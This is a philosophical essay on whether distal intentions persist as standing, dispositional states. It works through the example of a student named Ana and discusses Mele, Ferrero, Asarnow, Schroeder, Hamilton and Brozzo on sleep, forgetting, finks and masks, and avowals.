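In 1994 Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs, which a person already has although they are not occurrent, from dispositions to believe, which lead a person to form a belief if the question comes up. Ana, for example, has never considered whether her supervisor weighs less than a grand piano. She would say yes at once if someone asked, but she is only disposed to believe it. Paterson argues that philosophers have misapplied the contrast between occurrent and dispositional belief, and so credit people with too many beliefs.

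The same distinction applies to intentions. Suppose a friend is moving house next month, and Ana would agree to help as soon as he asked. He has not asked, and she has not thought about it. She is not wondering where to borrow a van, and if a wedding invitation arrives for the same day, she will accept it without any sense of conflict. She is ready to form an intention to help but does not have one yet, just as wet clay would become fragile if fired but is not fragile yet.

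This makes asking people a poor test of what they intended beforehand. If Ana's brother asks whether she intends to help with the move, she may decide on the spot and truthfully answer "Yes". Crane and Farkas make the related point that finding out what one wants is often hard to separate from coming to want it. Whether Ana had kept the day free is better evidence of what she intended before her brother asked.

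### Desires, policies and traits

The multi-track account distinguishes intentions from similar mental states by their patterns of triggers and manifestations. A standing desire can have some of the same manifestations as an intention. Once Maja realises that she wants to live abroad, she looks into jobs and schools, as someone who intended to move would. But she does so to decide whether to move, and she may conclude that moving would disrupt her children too much and put the question off for a few years. If she intended to move, she would be looking into schools to work out how to move, and she would be disposed to turn down a long contract at home.

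A general policy, such as Ana's policy of not working on Sundays, is closer to an intention, and Bratman counts policies as intentions with general content. Ana's intention to finish the doctorate is fulfilled once she has the degree, and she then stops looking for grants. Her policy, however, is never completed, because every Sunday triggers it again.

Character traits are the hardest to separate from intentions on Schwitzgebel's account, since he thinks that traits and attitudes have the same structure. His example is liking to take it easy, which could be either. Still, Ana's diligence differs from her intention in at least two ways. It has no particular end, so it shows in her cooking as well as in her footnotes. It also doesn't change in response to the same information. If the university abolished doctorates tomorrow, Ana would give up her intention as soon as she believed the announcement,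 but she would remain just as diligent.

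## Arguments from sleep, forgetting and the number of our goals

In *Zettel*, Wittgenstein (1967) writes that an intention is not a state of consciousness and lacks "genuine duration". He asks whether a man who says that he intends to leave tomorrow has this intention the whole time or on and off, and both answers sound wrong. "The whole time" suggests something going on in him without a break, like a ringing in the ears. "On and off" would mean that he keeps changing his mind, dropping the intention and taking it up again. Wittgenstein's diagnosis is that people have mistakenly looked for intentions among sensations.

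That remark need not conflict with saying that Ana has intended to finish her doctorate since March. Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, points out that people can sensibly date things that nobody could time with a stopwatch. Someone may have understood the scoring of one-day cricket from the day she studied the rules until the day they changed. Wittgenstein thought that dispositions differ from states of consciousness, such as pain, in that one cannot spot-check whether they are still going on. Mole suggests that some of Wittgenstein's awkward questions about timing point towards a dispositional analysis. They don't amount to an argument for one, however, because, as Mole says, awkward questions about whether the chicken or the egg came first don't show that there are no chickens.

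### The argument from sleep

Ana's case gives a more explicit argument.

1. Ana intends to finish her doctorate all year, including while she is in dreamless sleep.
2. No occurrent state with that content lasts all year.
3. So there are times when Ana has the intention and it is not occurrent.

The conclusion is the persistence claim, and it allows that her intention may be occurrent at other times.

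The first premise rests mainly on how people talk about intentions. Mele (2018), in *Intenciones efectivas*, the Spanish edition of his *Effective Intentions*, recalls telling his father that he intended to go to Corsica. After midnight a day later, his father passed this on to Mele's sister, without first ringing to find out whether Mele was awake and perhaps believing he was asleep. The report was still correct. The story shows that people don't treat being awake as a condition of intending something. They could be speaking loosely, as when someone says at midnight that the corner shop sells bread.

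Someone who takes this view might say that Ana's intention to finish comes and goes. Wittgenstein would reply that she never drops it. A student who gives up every Sunday evening and changes his mind every Monday has an intermittent intention, and Ana is not like him. But this reply is weaker than it looks, because people can lose an intention without dropping it, for instance by forgetting it for good. Perhaps sleep interrupts Ana's intention without any change of mind. If so, we need to know how she gets it back.

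One suggestion is that Ana forms her intention afresh each morning. If this means that she decides again, it conflicts with the point of deciding in advance. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, observes that forming an intention makes it rational, from the agent's own point of view, to follow through later, even if she would change her mind if she deliberated again. A dieter offered dessert can stick to his diet for this reason, as long as he doesn't reconsider it. If Ana decided anew every day, her decision in March would not make it rational in this way to continue, and she could give up the doctorate on one bleak morning in February.

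Some scientists explain long projects as series of decisions about the next step. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) tests this idea against the case of someone who has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. The paper argues that models in which every choice concerns the next step, guided by expected rewards, cannot explain this satisfactorily. A defender of these models could reply that anyone who acts on Monday did not find the task so unpleasant compared with the alternatives. That reply seems too easy, because it implies that people who resist temptation were never tempted.

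These models also need a stable map of the agent's options and their values to last overnight. So their defenders can say that Ana's values and beliefs persist while her intention does not. But suppose that in March she had to choose between writing about canals and writing about lighthouses, found no reason to prefer either, and picked canals. Her values and her beliefs about the two topics do not explain why she works on canals each morning rather than lighthouses. She might remember picking canals and treat that as a reason to pick them again, but she seems to carry on with them without picking again.

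The remaining possibility is that her intention comes back without any decision when she wakes up. Then something in her kept its content through the night and also kept the question of what to do settled. It would have to do the same during the day, whenever she became absorbed in a crossword. Wittgenstein asked whether someone who understands a sentence for an hour is "always starting afresh", and the same question seems apt here. If her supervisor rang at three in the morning to ask what she intended to do, he would be asking about whatever lasts through the night, even if one refuses to call it an intention.

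If occurrent states are conscious, dreamless sleep makes the second premise true, but on Bartlett's account something unconscious might stay active all night. That activity would have to belong to this particular intention and continue through every night of the year and every crossword. Psychologists have tested whether delayed intentions stay active over much shorter periods. Ana's case does not rule out such continuous activity for one important intention, but she has many other intentions.

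### Dozens of intentions at once

On an ordinary Wednesday Ana intends to finish her doctorate, apply for the grant, return two library books by Friday, ring her aunt on Sunday, see the dentist in March, teach a seminar in the autumn and repaint her kitchen before the lease ends. She could extend the list to several dozen. She can attend to very few of these at once, so at any moment she has many intentions that she isn't attending to. This argument from number avoids an objection to the argument from sleep, that sleepers have no intentions, because Ana is awake throughout.

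The items on her list already affect what she does, which counts against the objection that she does not have most of these intentions yet and is only ready to form them, as she is ready to help a friend move house if he asks. When someone suggests dinner on Sunday, for example, she says it will have to be after eight because of her aunt. Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, makes the related point that people need to remember their commitments when they plan other things that might conflict with them.

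It is harder to say how many intentions Ana has. Her calendar has forty entries, and perhaps she has a single intention to follow it rather than forty separate ones. This may be true of the dentist appointment, which she has not thought about since she made it. Without the calendar, she would agree to be in another city that day. But she takes the aunt, the seminar and the doctorate into account without looking anything up, so her intentions about them are not just calendar entries. Counting this way shortens the list of her intentions, but probably not enough for her to attend to all of them.

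Some psychologists have used "intention" in a way that would make the list of a person's intentions very short. Wu, in *Movements of the Mind. Post 3*, quotes a passage in which Miller, Pribram and Galanter, who introduced the notion of working memory, suggest that people put a plan into a quick-access memory while they carry it out. They call the unfinished parts of that plan "intentions". This is a reasonable description of a cook halfway through a recipe, but it would mean that Ana stops intending to finish her doctorate whenever making lunch leaves no room in that memory for her thesis.

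The argument from number concerns attention, and unconscious processes may not be limited in the same way. All of Ana's intentions could be active at once without her noticing. But it is harder to believe that her brain keeps the library books and the kitchen active all year than that it does so for the doctorate. *A new cognitive model of long-term memory for intentions* (Grünbaum, Oren and Kyllingsbæk, 2021) describes remembering what to do as a race, partly governed by chance, between many intentions stored in long-term memory. If something like this is right, a simpler possibility is that Ana's intentions compete only when she needs one of them and are idle the rest of the time.

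### Al and the corkscrew

If Ana's supervisor woke her up, she could tell him what she intends. But people who are wide awake sometimes cannot say what they intend. Medical Xpress (2022) puts the probability of forgetting an intention at 3 to 10 per cent, and mentions a diary study in which more than half of everyday memory failures were forgotten intentions. The first figure also means that people remember at least nine intentions in ten, which would be very surprising if nothing lasted from the decision to the action. It remains unclear what we should say about the intentions they forget.

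Mele's *Persisting intentions* (2007) begins with a man called Al, who notices a corkscrew on the counter while sweeping his kitchen floor. He intends to put it in its drawer as soon as he has finished the floor. By the time he has returned the broom and dustpan to the closet, he has forgotten what he was going to do, though he knows there was something. He looks around the room and tries to remember, and within a minute or so he does, without having seen the corkscrew again. He then puts it away. Mele asks whether Al had one intention that lasted from when he acquired it until he put the corkscrew away.

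If he did, a person can intend to do something even while trying and failing to say what it is. Al's experience fits this well, though it may sound odd. Wittgenstein describes someone who wonders what he was looking for in a drawer and then remembers that it was the photograph. He has recovered the connection between what he is doing and what went before. Wittgenstein contrasts him with someone who notices that he is rummaging in a drawer, asks himself why, and answers "I want to see the photograph". This second person says "I want" rather than "I wanted" because he opened the drawer more or less automatically and only interpreted his action afterwards. Al is like the man who remembers, and he would be right to say "That's what I was going to do".

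Mele's account of standing intentions as a kind of disposition to have occurrent ones supports the same conclusion. On this account, Al kept his intention during the forgetful minute if he kept the disposition. The best evidence that he did is that he soon had an occurrent intention to put the corkscrew away without an external prompt. Schiller argues in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that someone can believe something without being disposed to judge that it is so. If intentions are similar, Al might still have had an intention he was no longer disposed to bring to mind, even if he had tried for an hour to remember it and failed.

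In *Intenciones efectivas*, Mele says that an intention can be occurrent either by being conscious or by helping to produce the intended action or the things needed for it, such as information about how to get to Corsica. Al's story is compatible with two explanations of why he looks around the kitchen. His belief that he had meant to do something may be enough to explain it, and if so, the intention about the corkscrew may be standing. But if that intention is itself causing the search, it is occurrent even while he cannot say what it is.

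Alternatively, Al may have lost his intention and later acquired it again, though his quick recovery suggests that he had not lost it. Wu's view that intention is a kind of practical memory might seem to support the lapse, since on that view forgetting looks like losing the intention. Wu imagines a person who cannot say what she is doing because a neuroscientist has disrupted her brain, leaving her with no intention to consult. This example shows that people who lose an intention forget what they are doing, but not that everyone who forgets has lost the intention.

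If Al's intention did lapse, intentions can have gaps, and it is easier to believe that Ana's has one every night. The two cases would still differ, because Ana can answer as soon as someone wakes her and Al cannot answer at all. A defender of the gap also has to explain how Al got his intention back. He may have remembered that he had intended to put the corkscrew away and then decided to do it. Deciding to put away a corkscrew takes almost no time, so it is hard to tell this apart from remembering to do it. With the doctorate the difference would be obvious, because making that decision again would probably take days.

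Clarke, in *I Didn't Think of That*, holds that people who forget still have their intentions. A parent who means to drop a child at daycare but arrives at work with the child in the back of the car still has the intention, but it fails to become occurrent when needed. Clarke also notes that people can keep a power when its manifestation is masked. Extreme stress, for example, may mask the capacity to remember something. Someone who thinks that intentions are dispositions could similarly say that Al remained disposed to put the corkscrew away once the floor was clean, but that something masked the disposition, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

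Whether this is right depends on what happened in Al's memory, since packing is outside the glass but his trouble was internal. If whatever underlies his intention was intact and he could not access it for a minute, it makes sense to speak of a mask. If it had itself changed, he was more like a glass softened by heat, which is not fragile again until it cools. The shortness of the gap favours the mask, but not decisively. Had Al gone to bed, found the corkscrew at breakfast and thought only that it belonged in the drawer, he would have formed a new intention. His old one would have been gone by then, though there may be no exact point at which it disappeared.

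### From standing to dispositional

Suppose that Ana has her intention while she sleeps and that it is not occurrent. The constitution claim still needs a further argument, most naturally an inference to the best explanation. Something about Ana while she is asleep must explain why she will resume work on canals without deciding to, keep Sunday evening free for her aunt and turn down a job. If the best explanation is that she has a set of dispositions to do these things, her intention probably consists in those dispositions.

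This explanation can also accommodate sleep. A sleeping Ana cannot turn down anything, but she can keep her dispositions, just as the guitarist Richard Thompson, in Clarke's example, keeps his general ability to play when he is sound asleep. He cannot play at that moment, even if there is a guitar beside the bed.

The competing explanation, a stored representation of the goal, fits the case of forgetful Al particularly well. While he had forgotten, he could not say what he was going to do, plan it or do it. When he remembered, he regained all three abilities at once, as one would expect if they depended on a single record that he couldn't retrieve for a minute.

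Records have their own weakness, which Grünbaum illustrates with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*. Shelby cannot form new long-term memories, so he leaves himself notes. When he reads a note telling him to find and kill a man, he cannot know whether it expresses an intention, describes something he has already done or is an order meant for someone else. He has to work out what the note means and then decide what to do. Grünbaum argues that moving the notes inside Shelby's head would not help, because remembering a commitment means being committed again rather than learning that one once was.

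If Grünbaum is right, a record of the words "finish the doctorate" is not an intention, however well Ana's brain preserves it. Defenders of stored representations can reply much as they did about Andi and the giraffes. They can require that Ana's mind store the record as something settled, so that she acts on it without reopening the question. Ana would answer her supervisor the same way whether her intention is that record or the dispositions that go with it, and Al would find his corkscrew on either view.

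## Objections to the dispositional account and replies to them

According to the constitution claim, Ana's intention is the same sort of thing as a glass's fragility, though with many more triggers and manifestations. Critics have pointed to several ways intentions and dispositions seem to differ, but some of their examples count only against a crude idea of what a disposition is.

### The theatre and the earthquake

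In *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, Gillessen (2017) discusses Schmidt, who intends to go to the theatre at seven but, being sensible, would stay away if an earthquake had just destroyed the city. His case suggests an argument against the constitution claim.

1. If intentions are dispositions, Schmidt is disposed to go to the theatre at seven.
2. Anyone who is disposed to go at seven is disposed to go even if there has been an earthquake.
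3. Schmidt is not disposed to go if there has been an earthquake.
4. So intentions are not dispositions.

Gillessen's own puzzle is about what Schmidt intends. If Schmidt intends to go and adds no conditions, it is hard to see how this differs from intending to go no matter what.

One answer would deal with both problems. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, argues that nearly all intentions have conditions in their content, most of them unstated. He distinguishes these from conditions for having an intention. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, the statue of a dead man will dine with Giovanni if he invites it. This could mean that an invitation would lead the statue to form an intention to dine, or that the statue already intends to dine if invited. Only in the second case is the condition part of the intention's content. Such a condition limits what counts as carrying out the intention.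 Suppose a nurse intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. If he dies in the night, she has not carried out her intention. Ferrero calls it moot, because she can no longer carry it out.

Gillessen illustrates this view with a simple version, in which Schmidt intends to go at seven if he then finds it advisable. He won't find it advisable after an earthquake, so he is not disposed to go. But the hidden clause is a problem in cases where people act against their own judgement. Gillessen's example is George, a student who decides to take heroin at nine although he thinks he shouldn't. If George intended to take it only if he then found it advisable, his intention would never lead him to take it, yet intentions like his often do lead to action. So his intention must lack the clause. But if his parents surprised him with a party in his room, he would be no more willing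 to take heroin in front of them than Schmidt is to walk through the ruins. Ferrero's version of the view is more complicated, but Gillessen doubts that it explains George's case any better.

It is also unclear where the conditions would stop. A builder who promises to mend a roof implies that he intends to do it, and in contract law he may be liable for fraud if he has no such intention. Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, points out that nobody who makes a promise intends to keep it whatever happens, so in a sense every promise comes with a conditional intention. But only some undisclosed conditions should count as fraud. A builder who means to turn up only if nobody offers him better work has deceived his customer, whereas one who would stop for an earthquake has not. If both have conditional intentions, something else has to distinguish them.

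In a later exchange with the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, Ferrero takes seriously the concern that his account might make most intentions conditional. Ludwig replies that the reasons for an intention are not part of its content. Schmidt may intend to go partly because he assumes the theatre will be standing, but his intention is simply to go. Ludwig's reply seems right, and it explains why only the first builder has hidden something about his intention.

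Ferrero and Ludwig also disagree about what happens when someone does have a conditional intention and its condition is met. Suppose Ana intends to speak in Lisbon if the organisers accept her paper, and in May they accept it. As Ferrero describes Ludwig's account, her conditional intention gives rise to a separate, unconditional one. Ferrero thinks the same intention continues. The multi-track account supports Ferrero's view, since Ana was already keeping the week free and the news only triggers more of the dispositions she already had.

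### Finks and masks

If Schmidt's intention has no hidden conditions, a defender of the constitution claim needs another reply to the argument. The second premise gets much of its appeal from the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, on which something is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Suppose the earthquake happens at five to seven, while Schmidt still intends to go. If his intention is a disposition to go at seven, the analysis implies that he would go.

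The conditional analysis is false, for reasons that *Teleological Dispositions* sets out. C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a wire that conducts electricity. As soon as a conductor touches the wire, the device stops the wire from conducting. Until then, the wire is disposed to conduct when touched, but it would not conduct if touched. A reverse version of the device makes a wire that doesn't conduct start conducting as soon as a conductor touches it, so the conditional is true although the wire lacks the disposition. A fink is anything that removes or adds a disposition when the disposition's trigger occurs.

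A mask leaves the disposition in place. A glass is still fragile when it is wrapped in packing, and a poison is still poisonous when an antidote saves someone who has swallowed it.

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Adding "in normal conditions" does little good, because masks are normal. For example, a man who is disposed to fall asleep when tired may lie awake because of street noise. If "normal conditions" means whatever conditions allow the disposition to manifest, the analysis becomes trivial. David Lewis preferred to make the trigger more specific, so that a poison is disposed to kill if swallowed without its antidote. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, replies that ordinary descriptions of dispositions are never that specific, and that if the laws of nature leave anything to chance, a glass may not break even when dropped in fully specified circumstances.

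Schmidt's case now looks less strange. The earthquake works like a fink, because he gives up his intention when he sees the ruins. The same thing can happen within a second. Asarnow describes a driver who decides to pull away from a stop sign immediately, notices a dog in the road, and changes her mind before her foot moves.

The second premise is also doubtful. Turyn treats the disposition to break when dropped as distinct from the disposition to break when dropped in bubble wrap, and most glasses seem to have the first without the second. Similarly, Schmidt can be disposed to go at seven without being disposed to go at seven in an earthquake. Someone could instead accept that he has this mad disposition but say that it does no harm, because his habit of reconsidering when things change drastically will keep him at home. Either way, Schmidt's readiness to reconsider keeps him safe, and the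 multi-track account already counts that readiness as part of having an intention.

Gillessen describes a variation that is harder for single-track accounts to handle. Suppose Schmidt thinks seriously about earthquakes, considers the looters, and decides to go anyway. He would answer "Yes" if asked whether he will go in an earthquake, he makes no plans that conflict with going, and he stops deliberating. Then the ground shakes, and he drops the idea in horror. He seems to have intended to go in an earthquake, although he was never going to. An account on which his intention depends only on what he would have done at seven implies that he had no such intention. A multi-track account can allow that he did, because he had most of the relevant dispositions until the ground moved.

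### Lying in bed

Ana's alarm goes off at six. She decides to get up now and knows that she has decided. Nothing is stopping her, but she lies there for ten minutes without changing her mind, and then gets up. Asarnow calls this execution failure in *On Not Getting Out of Bed*. Ana is not procrastinating in the usual way, since she intends to get up now, not just at some point this morning. She also hasn't forgotten her intention and isn't paralysed.

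The philosopher John Broome denies that people can fail to do what they intend when nothing prevents them. He holds that an intention to get on a bus is a kind of disposition to get on it, and that people do what they are disposed to do unless something prevents them. So if Ana stays in bed when nothing prevents her from getting up, she does not intend to get up. Anyone who finds her case familiar can argue instead that intentions are not dispositions, because this kind of execution failure would then be impossible, and it is common.

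Asarnow replies that Broome's argument needs the simple conditional, and that few philosophers could accept both of the argument's premises. Those who think intentions are dispositions to act usually think so because they take all motivating states to be dispositions to act, including desires. But a person can want seltzer and want coffee when he can order only one. If each desire were a disposition that had to manifest when the time came, he would order both. Broome could say that only intentions work like this, but then nobody could intend two things that she knew to be incompatible. On the usual view, people sometimes do, though irrationally.

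The natural alternative is that Ana's desire to stay warm masks her disposition to get up. Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi, hold that only something outside an object can mask its dispositions. A pillow that saves a falling glass meets this condition, but Ana's desire doesn't, because it is part of her. The restriction is controversial, and Clarke has argued against it. Turyn mentions drunkenness, a state of the drinker that seems to interfere with the drinker's own capacities.

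*Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a computer whose processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many processes. The computer has fans for this reason. They mask the processor's disposition, but the computer as a whole is not disposed to overheat. Choi thinks that what people are disposed to do depends on their whole psychology. A critic could therefore say that a part of Ana is disposed to get up, but that Ana herself, who loves warm beds, is not. This would matter for the constitution claim, which is about Ana's dispositions and not those of a part of her.

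But her intention disposes her to do more than get up. If her brother rang, she would say that she was just getting up. She feels uncomfortable about the time and would not let him bring her breakfast in bed. After ten minutes she gets up without making a new decision. Ana as a whole has these tendencies, and they are hard to explain if she does not intend to get up. If she had none of them, and lay there contentedly until noon every day for a month, Broome's verdict would be much more convincing.

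The same point applies to long-term goals. A student may write nothing for forty mornings in a row because she dreads her supervisor's comments. Whether she still intends to finish her thesis depends on what she does at other times, such as when someone offers her a job.

A mask explains why Ana stays in bed, but not why she is irrational. A pillow can mask a glass's disposition to break when it falls, but the glass is not at fault for staying intact. Asarnow considers six explanations of what is wrong with Ana and finds none of them obviously right. One is that she fails to perform a mental act of willing herself to get up. But if an act of will only disposes a person to move, a strong enough desire to stay in bed could mask that disposition too.

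### Why conflicting intentions are irrational

A critic may argue that intentions are not tendencies, because intentions seem to come with rational requirements that tendencies lack. Suppose Ana intends to speak in Lisbon on the fourth of May and to sit an examination at home on the same day, and knows that she cannot do both. She is being irrational. Suppose instead that she tends to fall asleep in warm rooms and to talk too much when she is nervous. An overheated interview room will trigger both tendencies, which is awkward for her but not irrational.

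This doesn't follow, because a requirement could apply to some tendencies and not to others. Asarnow reports Bratman's more recent view that intentions aim at the coordinated and effective control of action. Incompatible intentions are bound to frustrate that aim. Desires have no such aim, so there is nothing wrong with wanting both seltzer and coffee. A defender of the constitution claim can draw the same distinction among tendencies. Ana's intention to go to Lisbon includes a tendency to keep her other plans compatible with going, and that tendency has failed. Her sleepiness in warm rooms includes no such tendency.

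Asarnow's last proposal generalises this thought by counting a person as irrational whenever one of her intentions fails to perform its role properly. This principle covers the morning in bed as well as the double booking. Asarnow worries that it may not explain much, since philosophers want to know which requirement a person has violated and why it is a requirement. The word "properly" is a further problem for a purely dispositional account, because it implies a standard. Most matches light when struck, but it does not follow that a damp match violates a standard by failing to light. The standard has to come from somewhere else, such as the purpose planning serves in people's lives.

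One could instead derive the standard from desires. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, considers Robert Audi's account, on which someone who comes to intend to mow a lawn thereby comes to want to mow it more than to do anything else. If desires provide reasons, the new intention brings a reason with it. Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs in this way, and one of Gillessen's examples supports this doubt. Meyer, a saleswoman driving to San Francisco, has no reason to prefer either of two highways and picks Highway 101. When a hitchhiker asks whether she will take it even if it rains, she reasonably says yes, since it would be raining on the other road too. Her choice settles which highway she will take, even though her reasons favor neither. Audi could say that by choosing she came to prefer Highway 101, but this "preference" seems to be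 no different from the intention.

A dispositional account does not supply the norms on intentions by itself, but its main rival has the same problem. A stored record of the words "speak in Lisbon" is no more subject to a requirement of consistency than a tendency is, until someone explains what the record is for. The objection also will not worry those who think there are only ordinary reasons for acting, with no special requirements on intentions.

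### Drifting into teaching

Tom, another student, has never thought about what to do after university. He loves explaining things, his parents and sisters are all teachers, he says yes whenever anyone needs a tutor, and he can't stand offices. Everyone who knows him can see that he will end up teaching. Tom is disposed to become a teacher without intending to.

The example as it stands does not count against the multi-track account, because Tom lacks many of the dispositions that an intention involves. He would miss the deadline for a teaching certificate without noticing, and he would feel no conflict about signing on to a fishing boat for three years. Gillessen makes a similar point about Schmidt, who was disposed to stay at home in an earthquake long before he had considered earthquakes. At that stage he was only ready to form an intention about them and did not yet have one.

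But a critic can add the missing dispositions. Suppose Tom never misses a deadline, collects certificates for fun, and would turn down the boat because he gets seasick. Because his mother likes to hear it, he tells people he is going to teach. He has nearly everything the account requires, yet he does not intend to teach. His tendencies all happen to fit an intention to teach, but they are unrelated to one another.

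An obvious remedy is to require that Tom represent teaching as his goal and that his tendencies depend on this representation. Whether this saves the account depends on what "represent" means. If it means that Tom must have a stored item that causes the tendencies, having the intention involves more than having the dispositions, and the constitution claim is false.

A weaker addition to the account may be enough. Suppose a doctor tells Tom that his voice would not last a year in a classroom. Someone who intended to teach would lose interest in the certificate, find another answer for his mother, and start to think about other careers, because his earlier behavior had all been for the sake of teaching. Tom would carry on collecting certificates. The defender can require that a person's tendencies change together in this way when he learns something new, and still remain within the account,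 because how they change is itself a fact about his dispositions.

Critics will ask why the tendencies that make up a distal intention occur together, and the most obvious answer is that the person has a stored goal. A defender of the dispositional account can agree, and reply that the stored goal would be the basis of the tendencies, while the intention consists in having them.

### "Because she was disposed to"

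Ana applied for the grant because she intended to finish. If her intention is a disposition to do things like applying for grants, citing the intention seems to explain very little. Molière mocked a similar explanation, in which a student says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a soporific power.

Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, objects to John Hyman's view that intentions are desires and that desires are dispositions. Schroeder argues that dispositions explain an action by showing that it belongs to a regular pattern, and so they have to last for some time. When a dinner guest passes the salt because his neighbour asks for it, he thinks it explains nothing more to add that the guest had a momentary disposition to pass it. Similarly, when a storm blows down a fence, it helps to say that the fence was rotten, but not that the fence was such that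 the storm would blow it down. In another of his examples, a selfish man sees a beggar one day and gives him £50. The man intends to do something generous but has no generous disposition, and crediting him with one that lasts two minutes explains nothing.

This is a good objection to treating the guest's intention as a disposition, but it has much less force against Ana's, which lasts for four years and shows itself in many ways. Her friends knew about it before she applied for the grant, because she had already turned down the boat. Turyn observes that people use dispositions to predict as well as to explain. Molière's student could predict only that people who take opium will fall asleep, whereas anyone who knows what Ana intends can predict that she will refuse a full-time job and be upset when the archive closes.

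Schroeder's second objection, which goes back to Ryle, is that dispositions are not causes. When we say that a man jokes about grave news because he is flippant, we are saying that he often does this sort of thing, and that is not a cause of the joke. So if Ana's intention is a disposition, it did not cause her to apply. The best reply appeals to the basis of the disposition. Something in Ana's brain made her apply, just as rotten wood made the fence fall, and when we mention her intention, we are saying what that thing in her brain disposes her to do. The weakness of this reply is that most people would say the intention itself made her apply. Those who identify the intention with a stored representation can say this directly.

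A further problem for both sides is that an intention can help to cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Schroeder imagines mentioning to an acquaintance that he half intends to go cycling in the summer. This reminds the acquaintance of the struggling local bicycle shop, and he describes its troubles so movingly that Schroeder buys a bicycle there out of pity. Hyman handles such cases by distinguishing manifestations from side effects. If a driver takes a sleeping drug, grows drowsy, crashes and is knocked out, the drug has made him unconscious without manifesting its power to send people to sleep.

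Schroeder answers that people often cannot trace these causal routes in themselves. A man might want to go on cycling tours, to help the shop and to impress his neighbours. He can honestly give the first as his reason for buying a bicycle without knowing which of these wants caused him to buy it.

### Knowing what one intends

The same contrast appears when people say what they intend. If the aunt asks Ana about next year, Ana says that she is going to work on her thesis without first inferring this from her recent behaviour, and her aunt takes her word for it. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wright (1998) uses "avowal" for a statement about oneself that has this authority and does not rest on inference. Conceit, by contrast, is partly a disposition to form certain beliefs, and other people often notice a man's conceit before he does.

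Hamilton (2008), in *Intention and the Authority of Avowals*, concludes that intentions are neither dispositions nor motivating states that underlie dispositions. Ana's answer expresses direct knowledge of something she is going to do, which she does not get by examining her present state. Hamilton suggests that avowals of intention, and perhaps intentions themselves, are a kind of prediction that does not rest on evidence.

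The usual reply is that saying what one intends is one of the manifestations of intending it, so Ana doesn't need to study her tendencies before answering her aunt. This is not enough on its own, because a conceited man's boasting manifests his conceit without giving him knowledge that he is conceited.

Ana's statement differs from the boaster's because it is about the same thing as her intention, namely next year's work, whereas he talks about his triumphs and not about his conceit. Hamilton is right that she is talking about the future and not about her dispositions, but it does not follow that her intention isn't a disposition. When she says "It's raining", she is talking about the weather, and her belief that it is raining could still be a disposition. Peacocke (2018), in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, argues that people can attribute a belief to themselves by judging the matter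 in question, and can attribute intentions to themselves in a similarly direct way. Ana can answer her aunt by considering what to do next year, a question she has already settled.

Ana's aunt has good reason to believe her, because settling a question normally brings the other dispositions with it. But if Ana said every Christmas that she was going to finish, and had not opened the file since June and had taken a full-time job in another city, her aunt would stop believing that she intended to, however sincere she sounded. People have less authority about their four-year intentions than about whether they have a headache. We should expect this on a dispositional account, since a sincere statement is only one of an intention's many manifestations.

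None of these objections shows that Ana loses her intention when she falls asleep. Tom's case and Molière's joke count only against the constitution claim, as do the earthquake and the morning in bed if they have any force, because a stored goal could last through the night without being a disposition. Only Hamilton's suggestion might count against the persistence claim. Ana isn't predicting anything while she sleeps, so if an intention is a prediction, she can have one then only if predictions, like beliefs, can be standing states.

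## Accounts that do without a standing distal state

Some philosophers think Ana's distal intention is a set of dispositions, and others think it is a stored goal. Both groups take her to be in a state of intending that lasts through the night and is separate from her actions and other attitudes. Several other philosophers reject some part of this. If they are right, the question of what her standing intention consists in may disappear or become a question about something else.

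### One intention from decision to finish

Pacherie and Mele distinguish distal intentions from the proximal ones that people have when they act. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that one kind is enough. Suppose someone at a meeting intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. Ten minutes later she realises the time has come, and would now say "I intend to raise my arm now". Brozzo thinks she would be expressing the same intention in different words, just as "Today is a beautiful day", said on Monday, expresses the same thought as "Yesterday was a beautiful day", said on Tuesday. The intention starts to move her because she has kept track of the time. Similarly, nobody thinks a person who wants to keep an appointment at three o'clock needs an extra "desire in action" when three o'clock comes.

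Some defenders of two kinds of intention reply that the later one is more detailed. Brozzo answers with an example from O'Shaughnessy, in which a swimmer decides on Monday to swim the English Channel at six on Tuesday morning. Halfway across, he also intends to keep to breaststroke. If he lost Monday's intention, he would join his friends in the boat, so that intention is still driving the action. The intention about breaststroke also helps him plan, because it settles which stroke to use until he finds that he is tiring too early and has to think again. Both intentions therefore help him plan and act. Brozzo concludes that intentions should be ranked by content instead of sorted by time. One intention ranks above another if the agent can carry out the first by carrying out the second, as Ana can finish her doctorate by writing chapter three.

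This seems right about the swimmer, but it is harder to apply to people who never start what they intend to do. Suppose Ana intends to begin chapter three on the first of June. On that day she knows the date and has not changed her mind, but she reads newspapers until bedtime. Someone who believes in both distal and proximal intentions can say that she had the distal one but never formed the proximal one. Brozzo has to say that Ana's single intention did not gain enough force when she saw the date, and leaves open how seeing the date gives an intention force. This objection is not decisive, since the two-intention view also has to explain why no proximal intention formed.

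Brozzo's view makes little difference to the case of Ana asleep. On this view, her intention is a mental state that lasts until she drops it or finishes carrying it out, so the persistence claim is true, and the state could still be a disposition. But it could not be a disposition to form a different kind of intention, a proximal one. Its manifestations would have to be her actions and her more specific plans.

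McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, also argues for a single intention, but conceives of it differently. His example is a pedestrian who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. John Searle held that when she sees the green light, her prior intention begins to generate new intentions directed at her limb movements. McDowell replies that the intention she already had becomes an intention in action, provided that she knows the time has come, has neither forgotten nor changed her mind, and meets no obstacle. This intention persists as she crosses, but its shape changes as more of the street lies behind her and less ahead.

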